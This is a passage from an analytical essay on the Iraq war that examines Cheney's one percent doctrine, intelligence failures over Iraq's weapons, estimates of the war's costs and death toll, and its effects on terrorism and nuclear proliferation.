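An official's statement that he has no doubt about a threat does not show that he thought the chance was small and acted anyway. Someone who believes Suskind could argue that an official who follows the rule and treats a threat as certain will also talk as if it were. But the phrase "in terms of our response" separates what officials do from what they believe. An official who says he has no doubt has either confused the two or is misleading his audience.

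The intelligence agencies did not think the chance was small either. In the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) of their joint National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of assessment they produce, they stated flatly and with high confidence that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They put the chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme at 50 percent.

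Given estimates like these, the doctrine added very little to the case for war. If officials took "high confidence" to mean 90 percent, treating the weapons as certain would have overstated the benefit of removing them by only about a ninth, compared with a hundredfold if the chance had been one percent. A 90 percent chance also far exceeds a preponderance of evidence, the standard Cheney had dismissed. Waldron similarly wrote in the London Review of Books that very few of the people who sincerely thought Iraq might have such weapons would have put the probability as low as one percent, and many might have said one in three or one in five.

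### The link to terrorists

Cheney's remark was about al-Qaeda, though, and an Iraqi stockpile did not mean that an American city would be attacked. The agencies could say much less about that risk. They had low confidence in their ability to judge whether Saddam would attack the American homeland secretly, or whether in desperation he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda. (Low confidence means that the analysts had little evidence, not that they thought the event unlikely.) They wrote that Iraq seemed, for the time being, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States because Saddam feared giving Washington a stronger reason for war.

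A one percent threshold would have made a real difference to the question of whether terrorists would get Iraq's weapons and use them. If Iraq was 90 percent likely to have the weapons, a chance of about one in ninety that this would happen was enough to bring the overall probability to one percent, and nobody could have shown that the chance was lower. Cheney told the veterans in Nashville that containment could not work when dictators with such weapons "are prepared to share them with terrorists", but he did not estimate how likely Saddam was to do so.

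But the agencies' reasoning about this step weighed against war. They thought Iraq would probably attempt attacks on the United States if Saddam believed that an assault threatening his regime was imminent or unavoidable. They considered helping al-Qaeda an "extreme step" that he might take as a last chance for revenge. The estimate therefore gave any official worried about the danger Cheney described in November 2001 a reason not to corner Saddam. If the doctrine shaped the decision at this point, officials applied it to the danger of leaving Saddam in power but not to the danger of removing him.

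### Other reasons for war

Some of the administration's reasons for wanting Saddam gone had nothing to do with the probability of an attack. In Nashville Cheney predicted that regime change would encourage moderates across the Middle East, make extremists rethink their strategy and help the Israeli-Palestinian peace process. He also wanted a democratic Iraq that respected the rights of every ethnic and religious group. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said after the invasion that weapons of mass destruction were "the one reason everyone could agree on". The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, quotes him as adding that the government chose it for "bureaucratic reasons". He did not say the fear of weapons was false.

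In evidence that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, Blair says that Iraq was the place to take a stand on WMD because it had broken UN resolutions and had used such weapons before. He thought that if repressive states went on developing them, those states and the new global terrorism would at some point come together. By this argument, Iraq was the right country to make an example of, whether or not it was the most likely source of a terrorist bomb. In Waldron's harsher version, the real purpose was to "teach the world a lesson" about defying the United States, and the weapons were an argument that would work with the public.

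Later accounts still disagree about why the United States invaded Iraq. The historian Melvyn Leffler, in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), argues that Bush, not Cheney, was in charge of Iraq policy, and that fear of another attack combined with American power and hubris to produce the war. Ahsan Butt, a political scientist, argues in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019) that the war was meant to restore America's standing after September 11 by publicly crushing an enemy. The journalist Robert Draper, in *To Start a War* (2020), describes officials searching for evidence to support conclusions they had already reached. Steve Coll's *The Achilles Trap* (2024) presents the crisis partly from the perspective of Saddam, who assumed the CIA was good enough to know he had no weapons of mass destruction.

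Cheney's rule plays some part in Leffler's account, as one expression of a fear that many officials shared. It plays almost no part in Butt's, because a government that wants to demonstrate its strength needs an enemy it can beat, and the probability that the enemy will attack hardly matters. The choice of Iraq fits Butt's account better, since under the rule Pakistan, whose scientists had sketched a bomb for bin Laden, would have come first.

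Bush's conduct is also evidence that Cheney's thinking didn't decide the matter by itself. Rice recalled in her memoir, which the Iraq Inquiry cites, that Bush asked her to call Cheney after the Nashville speech and tell him that the president hadn't yet made a decision. Cheney had said that new inspections would provide "no assurance whatsoever" and might give false comfort. Bush went to the United Nations and got the inspectors back into Iraq anyway, although by December he had come to share Cheney's opinion of inspections.

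The claim that the doctrine caused the war is weak. No document or testimony shows that anyone invoked a one percent chance when deciding to invade Iraq. Even if Cheney had not stated the doctrine in November 2001, Bush would still have had the September 11 attacks, an intelligence estimate full of confident judgments, and several other reasons to remove Saddam.

### Did it lower the standard of evidence?

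Suskind's claim that Cheney separated analysis from action has better support, partly from the order of events. When Cheney said in August 2002 that there was no doubt about Iraq's weapons, the agencies had not written a comprehensive joint assessment of them since December 2000 and had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to them. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, the request for one came from members of that committee in September, when the debate about military action was already under way. If the government had wanted to base its decision about war on analysis, it would have asked for that analysis much sooner.

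The agencies' eventual analysis of Iraq's weapons was poor. In July 2004 the Senate committee unanimously concluded, in findings reprinted by the Acronym Institute, that most of the key judgments were overstated or went beyond the raw intelligence, and that the agencies had failed to explain their uncertainties. The committee blamed "group think". Jay Rockefeller, its senior Democrat, said in *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004) that the agencies had presumed from the start that Iraq had the weapons, never questioned it, and read nearly every ambiguous report as support. Stern and Wiener note that even the people gathering intelligence were instructed only to find details of the weapons, whose existence was taken for granted.

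In its letter to Bush, the WMD Commission (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all of" their pre-war judgments. According to its case study, the analysts began with a reasonable hypothesis, that a ruler who had used chemical weapons and hidden his weapons programmes before was probably hiding such programmes again. Over time they came to presume this was true, and in effect they required evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

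The clearest example is a set of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission observed that the theory had become almost impossible to disprove, because analysts counted both confirming and contradictory facts in its favour. Such reasoning cannot justify greater confidence, because if analysts would have taken an Iraqi admission as proof of a nuclear programme, they had to take a denial as at least slight evidence against one.

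Blix complained that Washington took "unaccounted for" to mean "existing", and the estimate itself contains another example. The agencies wrote that gaps in Iraq's accounting to earlier UN inspectors suggested that Saddam was hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. American searchers later found no evidence that he had kept any after 1991. The agencies also had high confidence that Iraq's weapons programmes included parts they were failing to detect.

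The evidence on biological weapons was worse still. Nearly everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile germ laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about Curveball arose before Powell's speech to the Security Council, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove doubtful material from the speech. The speech also included information from another source, whom the government had officially identified as a fabricator almost a year earlier.

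The State Department's intelligence bureau kept to a normal standard of evidence, which suggests that all this could have gone differently. The bureau believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, but did not think that what the United States had detected made "a compelling case" that he was pursuing them comprehensively. Like experts at the Department of Energy, it thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. It called the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". It said the evidence was inadequate, without claiming that Iraq had no programme, and declined to guess a date for a bomb.

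### Who lowered it?

The standard of evidence did fall, but the inquiries mostly attribute this to causes other than Cheney's rule. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts and traced much of the trouble to the shock of 1991. The British *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler report, gave a more general explanation, quoted by Stern and Wiener, that the memory of past failures "can cause over-estimation next time around". Stern and Wiener also cite Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general who studied his own country's mistakes about Iraq. Brom thought that analysts protect themselves with bleak forecasts, because they are heroes if the forecast comes true and everyone is too relieved to complain if it doesn't.

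These explanations don't depend on Cheney's influence. Analysts who had missed Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990 and the hijackers in 2001 already had good reason to fear missing another threat.

The finding about pressure is less reassuring than it sounds because the commission, as quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used" the intelligence. Cheney's rule was for policymakers, so the commission's mandate excluded the people most likely to have applied it. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) complained that without this information nobody could tell whether the agencies needed to be pushed harder, as the commission recommended, or had been pushed too hard already. An earlier Carnegie study (2004) compared the October estimate with previous assessments and concluded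 that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views began to influence the agencies unduly during 2002.

Analysts did face pressure over al-Qaeda. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that analysts told the Senate committee they had to reread old reports repeatedly in case they had missed connections between Saddam and bin Laden. They felt this pressure especially from the Defense Department. None said it had made them change a judgment, and many thought it had only made them thorough. Repeated questioning can improve analysis if officials question alarming reports as hard as reassuring ones. Here, officials were asking analysts to look again for links, as one would expect from people who thought missing a threat was the only serious mistake.

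Officials also lowered the standard of evidence in what they told the public. The CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate a week before Congress was due to vote, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004) found "striking differences" between it and the classified original. In Britain, according to Stern and Wiener's summary of the Butler report, the government's September 2002 dossier left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The claim that Iraq could deploy WMD within 45 minutes referred to weapons on a battlefield in Iraq, but that qualification disappeared as officials edited the drafts. Chilcot found that Blair had presented the threat to Parliament "with a certainty that was not justified".

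The case for war resembled an application of Cheney's rule, but officials departed from the rule by making the evidence look stronger than it was. Under the rule, weak evidence is enough to justify action. Officials who believed that, and expected the public to agree, could have published the caveats and still argued for war. They seem to have assumed that legislators and voters would apply a more ordinary standard and want to know that the weapons were probably there.

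The inspections had little effect on the decision to go to war, which is the better evidence for Suskind's claim. Bush gave up on them within weeks, and he did not change his mind when the inspectors had found no stockpiles by March. On 17 March the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which draws up assessments for the prime minister, was still advising Blair that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot concluded that the assessments should have been challenged but never were. The Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary* adds that the judgments relied too heavily on how Iraq had behaved in the past.

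An official who took the one percent doctrine literally would have no use for further evidence, and the leaders of both governments behaved much like such an official in the winter of 2002–03. But people who are already sure, or who have decided on war for other reasons, also ignore new evidence, so the leaders' behaviour is consistent with these explanations as well as with Suskind's account. Cheney's remark seems to have expressed, unusually frankly, a tolerance for weak evidence that was already spreading through the government, and his position probably helped it to spread.

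### Did it justify the war afterwards?

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons. In September 2004 the group, led by Charles Duelfer, reported that Saddam had ended his nuclear programme in 1991, and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year and abandoned its biological programme by 1996. Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once UN sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran, but he had no written plan and no group of officials working on one. Iraq's chemical industry could probably have started making large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months.

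The defence of the war had begun to change well before then. The Carnegie Endowment noted in January 2004 that the administration had talked first of actual weapons and massive stockpiles, then of weapons programmes, then of "capabilities", and finally of the capability that Iraq had sought. Blair changed his defence in the same way. After Duelfer reported, he told the House of Commons that Iraq might not have had stockpiles it could deploy, but that Saddam "retained the intent and the capability". Chilcot observed that this was not the explanation Blair had given before the war.

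Each of these claims was easier to support than the one before, but each also described a smaller danger. A stockpile can reach a terrorist tomorrow, while an intention to build one after sanctions end is much less likely ever to lead to an attack on New York or London. As the war's defenders fell back on weaker claims, they increasingly needed a principle under which a small chance of attack was enough to justify war. Blair supplied one in his Sedgefield speech when he asked whether people wanted to take the risk. Bush came close to stating one in March 2005. The WMD Commission had just told him that the agencies had overstated the threat, and he replied, in remarks that Stern and Wiener quote, that "the consequences of underestimating a threat could be tens of thousands of innocent lives".

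Cheney himself argued differently. On 18 July 2003 the White House declassified the estimate's key judgments. Ten days earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2006), Bush had authorised Cheney's chief of staff to disclose similar information to a reporter. On 24 July Cheney spoke at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and quoted the agencies' firm statements that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade (Fox News, *Cheney Defends Iraq War*). He said that dismissing such a warning "would have been irresponsible in the extreme" (The Washington Times, 2003). This defence relied on the agencies having believed the threat was real, and it didn't need the one percent doctrine.

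There is good evidence that leaders used precautionary arguments to justify the war afterwards, when the facts did not support their case, but little evidence that Cheney publicly defended the invasion with his own rule. Critics did more than he did to link the doctrine to the war. Waldron, for example, explained how it would justify an invasion even if there were only a one percent chance that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

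Duelfer's findings offer the war's defenders a respectable argument that sanctions were breaking down and Saddam was waiting for them to end. By late 1999, Iraq had come close to a de facto end to sanctions. But this is an argument that the threat would grow, and it depends on whether there was a better way than war to prevent that. Chilcot thought there was, concluding that Saddam posed no imminent threat in March 2003 and that the government could have adapted containment and continued it for some time, though war might have become necessary later.

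The Iraq Inquiry also considered the fear behind Cheney's remark, that terrorists would get such weapons from a state. It found the concern reasonable in general, but found nothing in the British intelligence assessments to suggest that Iraq itself posed such a threat.

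## What costs and dangers did the response create?

Stern and Wiener think the usual argument about Iraq, over whether the weapons existed, can't settle whether the invasion was right. The response to a real threat may do more harm than it prevents, and a response may be worthwhile even when nobody knows whether the threat is real, provided that it does little harm and the possible loss is large. They see the same confusion over climate change, where people fight about whether warming is "real" as though the answer would tell them which policies to adopt.

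They want officials to compare all the effects of a measure instead. Officials start with the reduction in the target risk, the danger the measure is meant to address, and add any side benefits. They then subtract the cost and the countervailing risks, which are those the measure creates or increases. (The harm *H* in the break-even formula is the cost plus the countervailing risks, less the side benefits.) Officials should do this for every serious option before acting, and again as the results come in.

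Stern and Wiener would include lost privacy in the comparison even if nobody can measure or price it, because the main purpose is to keep people from forgetting something important. They also allow for a "catastrophe premium". People seem to find the loss of 3,000 lives in one morning worse than 40,000 separate deaths on the roads, so a government may count a one percent chance of 500,000 deaths as worse than 5,000 deaths one at a time. The premium gives some weight to the dread behind Cheney's remark, but it applies equally to any catastrophe the response might cause.

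Terrorists also adapt to what governments do. When airports installed metal detectors, terrorists found other ways to attack planes, and when embassies put up concrete barriers, terrorists built larger bombs. The men who bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005 may have chosen trains because aircraft had become harder to attack. An official who assumes that terrorists won't adapt will overestimate how much a measure reduces the risk.

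### What did economists expect?

Before the invasion, the Bush administration was reluctant to say what the war would cost. Lawrence Lindsey, the president's economic adviser, said publicly that it might cost $100 billion to $200 billion, and evidently lost his job for it.

In 2002 the Yale economist William Nordhaus published two scenarios for the cost of a war in Iraq. In the favourable one, the war is short, oil production rises afterwards, and the total over ten years is $99 billion. In the unfavourable one, the fighting lasts at least eight months, the occupation is long, the war wrecks much of Iraq's oil industry, and the total is $1,924 billion. Of that, the fighting accounts for $140 billion, the occupation for $500 billion, and damage to oil markets and the wider economy for nearly $1,200 billion. Nordhaus warned that forecasts of this kind usually turn out too low. He did not count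 deaths or estimate the war's benefits.

By June 2005 the United States had spent over $150 billion on the war, about as much as Nordhaus had assumed for direct expenses over the whole decade in his favourable scenario. Oil had reached $60 a barrel, close to the $65 he had assumed for 2004 in his unfavourable scenario, though fast-growing demand from China had also pushed up the price.

Three economists at the University of Chicago, Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, tried to count the benefits of the Iraq war. In March 2003 they compared it with continued containment, which would have kept American forces around Iraq for as long as Saddam's regime lasted. They gave the regime a three percent chance of ending each year, so it would last about 33 years on average. They estimated that the war would cost $125 billion, far less than the $630 billion for containment, which included $380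 billion in military spending, $200 billion in extra homeland security and $50 billion in damage from another attack like September 11. They expected the war to kill 35,000 people, 30,000 of them Iraqi, but also to save at least 200,000 Iraqis from Saddam.

The forecast depended heavily on how many people would die if Saddam stayed in power. Davis and his co-authors attributed more than 200,000 deaths between 1991 and 2002 to the regime and to sanctions, and more than 400,000 in the decade before that to the war with Iran and the campaign against the Kurds. From these figures they inferred that removing Saddam would save 10,000 to 20,000 lives a year. Stern and Wiener object that this assumes both that he would have kept killing at the same rate and that whatever followed him would kill nobody.

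Some of the evidence about sanctions was also false. According to an LSE (2017) announcement of work by two of its researchers, reports that child deaths had almost doubled after 1990 were a "masterful fraud" by Saddam's government. There is no evidence that child mortality was unusually high between 1991 and 2003. Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food, but *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) notes that the government responded very quickly with household food rations. Any part of the 200,000 that came from the false reports should not be counted in the case for war.

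Containment also did harm. *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality*, a comparison of many countries, finds that sanctions damage health about as much as armed conflict does, and that American economic sanctions are among the most harmful. Anyone who opposed the war but wanted to keep the sanctions had to accept that the sanctions would probably kill people too.

The Chicago forecast left out the war's effects on oil prices and the wider economy, which make up more than half of the total in Nordhaus's unfavourable scenario. It also left out the chance that the war would cause terrorism, but it counted no benefit from spreading democracy or seizing weapons of mass destruction either. A later version assumed that leaving Saddam in power would raise the chance of a major terrorist attack by four percentage points every year, which adds up to 1.2 extra attacks over 30 years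 (0.04 × 30). The economics blog post *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) praised the paper as serious work but very much doubted this number.

In 2005 two other economists, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, estimated what the war had cost and saved so far, including the dollar value of deaths and injuries. Their middle estimate was $428 billion in costs and $116 billion in savings. For 2005 to 2015 they projected costs of $576 billion and savings of $313 billion. Davis and his co-authors had expected 35,000 deaths over three decades, but Wallsten and Kosec counted about 32,000 in less than three years. Most of the savings in their estimate came from assuming, as Davis and his co-authors had, that Saddam would have killed 10,000 people a year.

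The comparison values an American life at $6.5 million and an Iraqi one at $3.5 million, because economists usually assume that richer people will pay more to avoid a risk of death. The lower value for Iraqis reduces both the estimated costs of the war and the estimated savings, since most of the dead and most of the people the war supposedly saved were Iraqis. Valuing every life at $6.5 million would reduce the ratio of costs to savings from about 3.7 to about 2.8.

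### How much did the war cost in the end?

The administration originally estimated that the Iraq war would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. In *The Economic Costs of the Iraq War* (2006), Linda Bilmes and Joseph Stiglitz put the cost at more than $1 trillion if all American troops left by 2010, and perhaps more than $2 trillion if some stayed until 2015. They counted losses that don't appear in a defence budget. For example, a reservist's army pay is often less than the wage he gives up, and a disability pension is less than a wounded soldier would have earned. They also included the war's effect on American economic growth, but left out all the costs to Iraq and other countries.

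The Costs of War project at Brown University has kept the longest-running account. *Blood and Treasure* (2023), by its co-founder Neta Crawford, estimated that the United States had spent $1.79 trillion on war in Iraq and Syria since 2003, and that caring for veterans until 2050 would bring the total to $2.89 trillion. This total is similar to the 2006 estimate partly by coincidence, because Crawford left out wider economic losses but covered a longer period and included the later campaign against Islamic State in Syria. Either total is more than ten times the figure at which the war was supposed to be cheaper than containment, and still several times that figure after a generous allowance for inflation and Syria.

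Estimates of deaths vary much more, because researchers use two different methods. One method, used by the independent British project Iraq Body Count, is to count civilian deaths from violence that appear in press reports or in the records of hospitals, morgues and officials. This misses deaths that nobody reported. The other is to interview a random sample of households about who has died, compare the death rates before and after the invasion, and scale up the difference to the whole population. This catches unreported deaths, and it can include combatants and people who died because a hospital had closed. But a sample contains few deaths, so the margins of error are very large.

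*Mortality before and after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Roberts et al., 2004) used the household method, as did *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham et al., 2006). The Iraq Family Health Survey, by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization, appeared in 2008. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian et al., 2013) reported the last large survey.

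| Source | Period from March 2003 | Deaths counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | to September 2004 | All deaths above the pre-war rate | 98,000 (8,000–194,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues | to July 2006 | All deaths above the pre-war rate | 655,000 (393,000–943,000) |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | to June 2006 | Violent deaths | 151,000 (104,000–223,000) |
| Hagopian and colleagues | to mid-2011 | All deaths above the pre-war rate, including emigrants' families | About 460,000 |
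| Iraq Body Count | to the early 2020s | Reported violent deaths of civilians | 187,000–211,000 |
| Crawford | to March 2023 | Direct war deaths, including combatants | 281,000–315,000 |

The two surveys that end in the summer of 2006 are the hardest to reconcile. Burnham and colleagues estimated about 600,000 violent deaths, four times as many as the Iraq Family Health Survey. Both figures count violent deaths, so different definitions don't explain the gap. The Family Health Survey is more credible. Its interviewers visited more than 9,000 households, compared with fewer than 2,000 for Burnham's team, and the American Association for Public Opinion Research formally censured Burnham for refusing to disclose how his team had worked. The Family Health Survey's estimate may still be too low, because interviewers couldn't reach some of the most violent areas and families may not have trusted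 a government employee enough to tell the truth.

Violence probably killed about 300,000 people in Iraq in the twenty years after the invasion, around two-thirds of them civilians. Disease and broken services also killed people, but nobody knows how many. American forces killed a minority of the civilians, and insurgents, militias and later Islamic State killed most of the rest. But a comparison of consequences should count everyone who would have survived without the invasion, whoever killed them.

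Precision weapons protected civilians less than a widely used ratio, civilian deaths per American military death, suggests. In the figures that Stern and Wiener collected, that ratio fell from about 75 in the Second World War to about 13 in the first two years in Iraq. But Americans made up a far larger share of the military dead in Iraq than in the Second World War. In Iraq, about three civilians died for each military death on any side, much the same as in Vietnam.

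### Did the war create more terrorists?

In October 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, asked in a memo whether the United States was capturing, killing or deterring more terrorists each day than radical clerics were recruiting. "Our cost is billions against the terrorists' cost of millions," he wrote. Critics had warned that the invasion of Iraq would help terrorists recruit. Al-Qaeda told recruits that the United States was at war with Islam, and an American army occupying an Arab country seemed to confirm it. The photographs of American soldiers humiliating prisoners at Abu Ghraib made the claim easier to believe.

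Harsh measures meant to prevent terrorism can inspire more of it. For decades Israel demolished the homes of Palestinian militants' relatives to deter attacks. It stopped in 2005 after its own analysts found that the policy inspired more terrorism than it prevented.

In April 2006 the American intelligence agencies reached a similar conclusion about Iraq in a joint estimate, *Trends in Global Terrorism*. It called the war a "cause celebre" for jihadists, militants who see themselves as fighting a holy war. The agencies judged that jihadists were growing in number and spreading to more countries, and named Iraq as one of four main reasons. They also reported that American efforts had seriously damaged al-Qaeda's leadership. The estimate is strong evidence because the agencies worked for the government that had started the war, but the published part contains judgments rather than data.

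*The Iraq Effect* (2007), by the journalist Peter Bergen and the researcher Paul Cruickshank, compared the eighteen months between the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq with the three and a half years after the invasion. Fatal jihadist attacks rose from about 28 a year to about 200. Most of the increase was in Iraq, where terrorism is hard to separate from civil war. Outside Iraq and Afghanistan, attacks rose by a third, from about 28 a year to 37, and deaths rose by 12 percent. A comparison of two periods can't prove that the war caused the increase, and the first period was short. If it did, its effect outside the war zones was much smaller than the sevenfold overall rise suggests.

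Eliza Manningham-Buller, who ran MI5, Britain's domestic security service, from 2002 to 2007, told the Chilcot inquiry in 2010 that the Iraq war had radicalised some young British Muslims, "a few among a generation", who saw it as an attack on Islam. Before the war, she had considered the direct threat from Iraq limited and containable. Afterwards, MI5 had so many new leads that she asked for its budget to be doubled. She also said that the war had arguably given bin Laden his Iraqi jihad. Few people were better placed to know why people in Britain joined plots, but she could not say how many would have joined because of Afghanistan alone.

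Supporters of the war sometimes argued that Iraq drew jihadists away from American cities and into battle with American soldiers. Thousands of foreign fighters did go there. Stern and Wiener doubted there was serious evidence that this helped, and pointed out that the fighters who survived would be better trained. The 2006 National Intelligence Estimate gave the argument limited support. It judged that fewer fighters would carry on if the jihadists leaving Iraq looked defeated.

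After the invasion of Iraq, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant who was already in the country, built a small following into al-Qaeda in Iraq. American troops and Sunni tribesmen had nearly destroyed the group by 2010, but it recovered under the name Islamic State. Its commanders included former officers of Saddam Hussein's disbanded army. It captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in June 2014, and its members killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015.

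It is difficult to imagine Islamic State taking Mosul from Saddam, but the invasion was not the only cause of its rise. The civil war in Syria gave the group territory and recruits, and the Iraqi government alienated many Sunnis after the Americans left. Although a forecaster in 2003 could not have predicted those events, he could have predicted that al-Qaeda would try to exploit the collapse of the Iraqi state, so that risk belongs in an assessment made before the war.

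### The looted explosives

Officials feared that Saddam would give dangerous materials to terrorists, but the invasion created another way for terrorists to get them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had sealed 380 tons of high explosives and specifically warned the United States to guard them. After the war, Iraqi officials reported that looters had taken them. Satellite pictures showed that people had dismantled entire buildings full of precision equipment. According to a Carnegie Endowment report, thieves also took enough radioactive material for a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactivity, and perhaps biological materials. No terrorist is known to have used any of the looted material as a weapon of mass destruction, but insurgents needed high explosives for their roadside bombs.

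Stern and Wiener point out that the invasion would have been more dangerous if the governments had been right that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The military build-up gave Saddam months to move or hide any weapons, and he would have had little reason not to use them once he was about to lose power. Scientists who knew how to make such weapons could also have sold their knowledge after losing their jobs.

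Treating the weapons as certain helped the case for war less than it seemed to. Suppose that, if the weapons exist, they have a one percent chance of reaching terrorists while Saddam is in power, and a three percent chance if an invasion leaves the arsenals unguarded. If the weapons are 90 percent likely to exist, the invasion raises the overall danger from 0.9 to 2.7 percent. If they are only 10 percent likely to exist, it raises the danger from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. The danger triples in both cases, but the increase is larger when the weapons are more likely to exist. An official who is more convinced about the weapons therefore has more reason to worry about what will happen to them in a war, and to send enough troops to guard them.

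### Other threats and the next warning

Troops in Iraq were not available for use elsewhere. In 2006 the United States had about 140,000 troops there and about 20,000 in Afghanistan, where the Taliban were regrouping. The Army missed its 2005 recruiting target by more than 6,000 and kept some soldiers in service longer than they had expected. Stern and Wiener feared that Iraq was distracting Washington from Iran and North Korea, which were much closer than Iraq to having a nuclear weapon. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. More American troops would not necessarily have prevented this, since North Korean artillery could already reach Seoul and no one had an attractive military option. The argument that Iraq diverted troops is stronger for Afghanistan, where more of them had an obvious use.

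Another danger was that a false alarm would make people ignore a real one. Stern and Wiener compared this in 2006 to the boy who cried wolf. The best test came in August 2013, when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus. British intelligence judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible, and David Cameron, the prime minister, asked Parliament to support a military response. He acknowledged that Iraq had "poisoned" the well of public opinion. Parliament voted against him by 285 to 272. Some members voted no for other reasons, such as doubts about what air strikes would achieve, but with a margin of thirteen, the memory of Iraq could easily have decided the vote.

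An official who raises the alarm about every one percent threat will be wrong about 99 times in a hundred, and each false alarm makes the next warning a little less believable. This can lead people to dismiss a warning about a real threat. A person who considers only the chance of missing a threat will overlook this danger.

### What other governments learned

In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Libya admitted to having a nuclear weapons programme and agreed to dismantle it. Bush administration officials credited the example of Iraq. If they were right, the invasion had a large benefit, because Libya, unlike Iraq, was buying the equipment for a bomb.

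Sceptics replied that Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had reportedly been trying to strike a deal since the Clinton administration. He wanted an end to the isolation that had followed the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988. In October 2003 American and British officials had also intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made its nuclear programme hard to deny. The invasion of Iraq probably affected the timing, and fear may have helped Gaddafi make up his mind, but the war deserves only part of the credit because the negotiations offered him something he had wanted for years.

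Iran is a similar case. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon in the autumn of 2003. They attributed this to international pressure, and the presence of an American army in a neighboring country may well have been part of that pressure. But Iran continued to enrich uranium, which is the slower and more difficult part of making a bomb.

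North Korea drew the opposite lesson. In April 2003 its foreign ministry said the Iraq war showed that disarming through inspections invites war rather than preventing it, and that only a powerful deterrent could keep a country safe. The government had been pursuing a bomb long before then, so the statement may have been as much an excuse as a reason. But the argument became more convincing in 2011, when Western aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear programme. North Korea's government said at the time that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade.

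The threat of force can therefore lead a government either to abandon its nuclear weapons programme or to speed it up. A ruler whose programme is at an early stage may give it up in return for a good offer, but one who is close to a bomb, or who doubts that the offer will last, may hurry to finish. A forecast based only on cases like Libya, which gave up its programme, will be too favourable.

### What would have happened without the war?

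The war's clearest benefit was the end of Saddam's rule. He had started two wars, used poison gas on his own citizens and murdered opponents for more than two decades. Iraq has since held several national elections. In 2005 supporters of the war also credited it with elections in the Palestinian territories and Syria's withdrawal from Lebanon. Others thought the deaths of Yasser Arafat and the former Lebanese prime minister Rafiq Hariri mattered more.

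Whether the invasion saved lives overall depends on how many people would have died with Saddam in power. If violence killed 300,000 people over twenty years, an average of 15,000 a year, the Chicago economists' forecast of 10,000 to 20,000 lives saved each year would roughly balance the deaths. Their forecast is probably much too high, because it was partly extrapolated from the 1980s, when Saddam was fighting Iran and massacring Kurds, and from the years after 1991, when he crushed an uprising. Kenneth Roth, then the head of Human Rights Watch, argued in *War in Iraq: Not a Humanitarian Intervention* (2004) that an invasion to prevent slaughter would have been justified in 1988, but that the killing had ebbed by 2003 and the invasion came too late.

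Saddam's regime might also have collapsed without an invasion. Marginal Revolution suggested in 2006 that Iraq could have had a civil war sooner or later anyway. After Mosul fell, Blair argued that the Arab uprisings of 2011 would have reached Iraq and that Saddam would have responded as Bashar al-Assad did in Syria. This argument is serious because the Syrian war killed several hundred thousand people. But Saddam had survived an uprising before, and the possibility of a civil war in 2011 does not make the deaths in 2006 any less a cost of the invasion. Islamic State, which made the Syrian war worse, also grew out of the war in Iraq.

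Stern and Wiener accept that a final judgment on the Iraq war may be very difficult without a clear alternative history, but they think it is easier to say what officials could have foreseen. The dispersal of weapons materials, the humiliation that Muslims would feel under occupation and the benefit to al-Qaeda were all at least plausible before the war. When Blair told the Chilcot inquiry that nobody could have known the difficulties in advance, Chilcot replied that before the invasion officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity in Iraq.

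### Should someone review such decisions first?

The invasion of Iraq did not have to pass the kind of review that the American government requires for costly health and environmental rules, such as a limit on arsenic in drinking water. An agency that wants to impose such a rule has to submit an analysis of its benefits, costs and side effects to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which can send the proposal back if the analysis is poor. Ronald Reagan set up this system in 1981, and presidents of both parties have kept it in some form.

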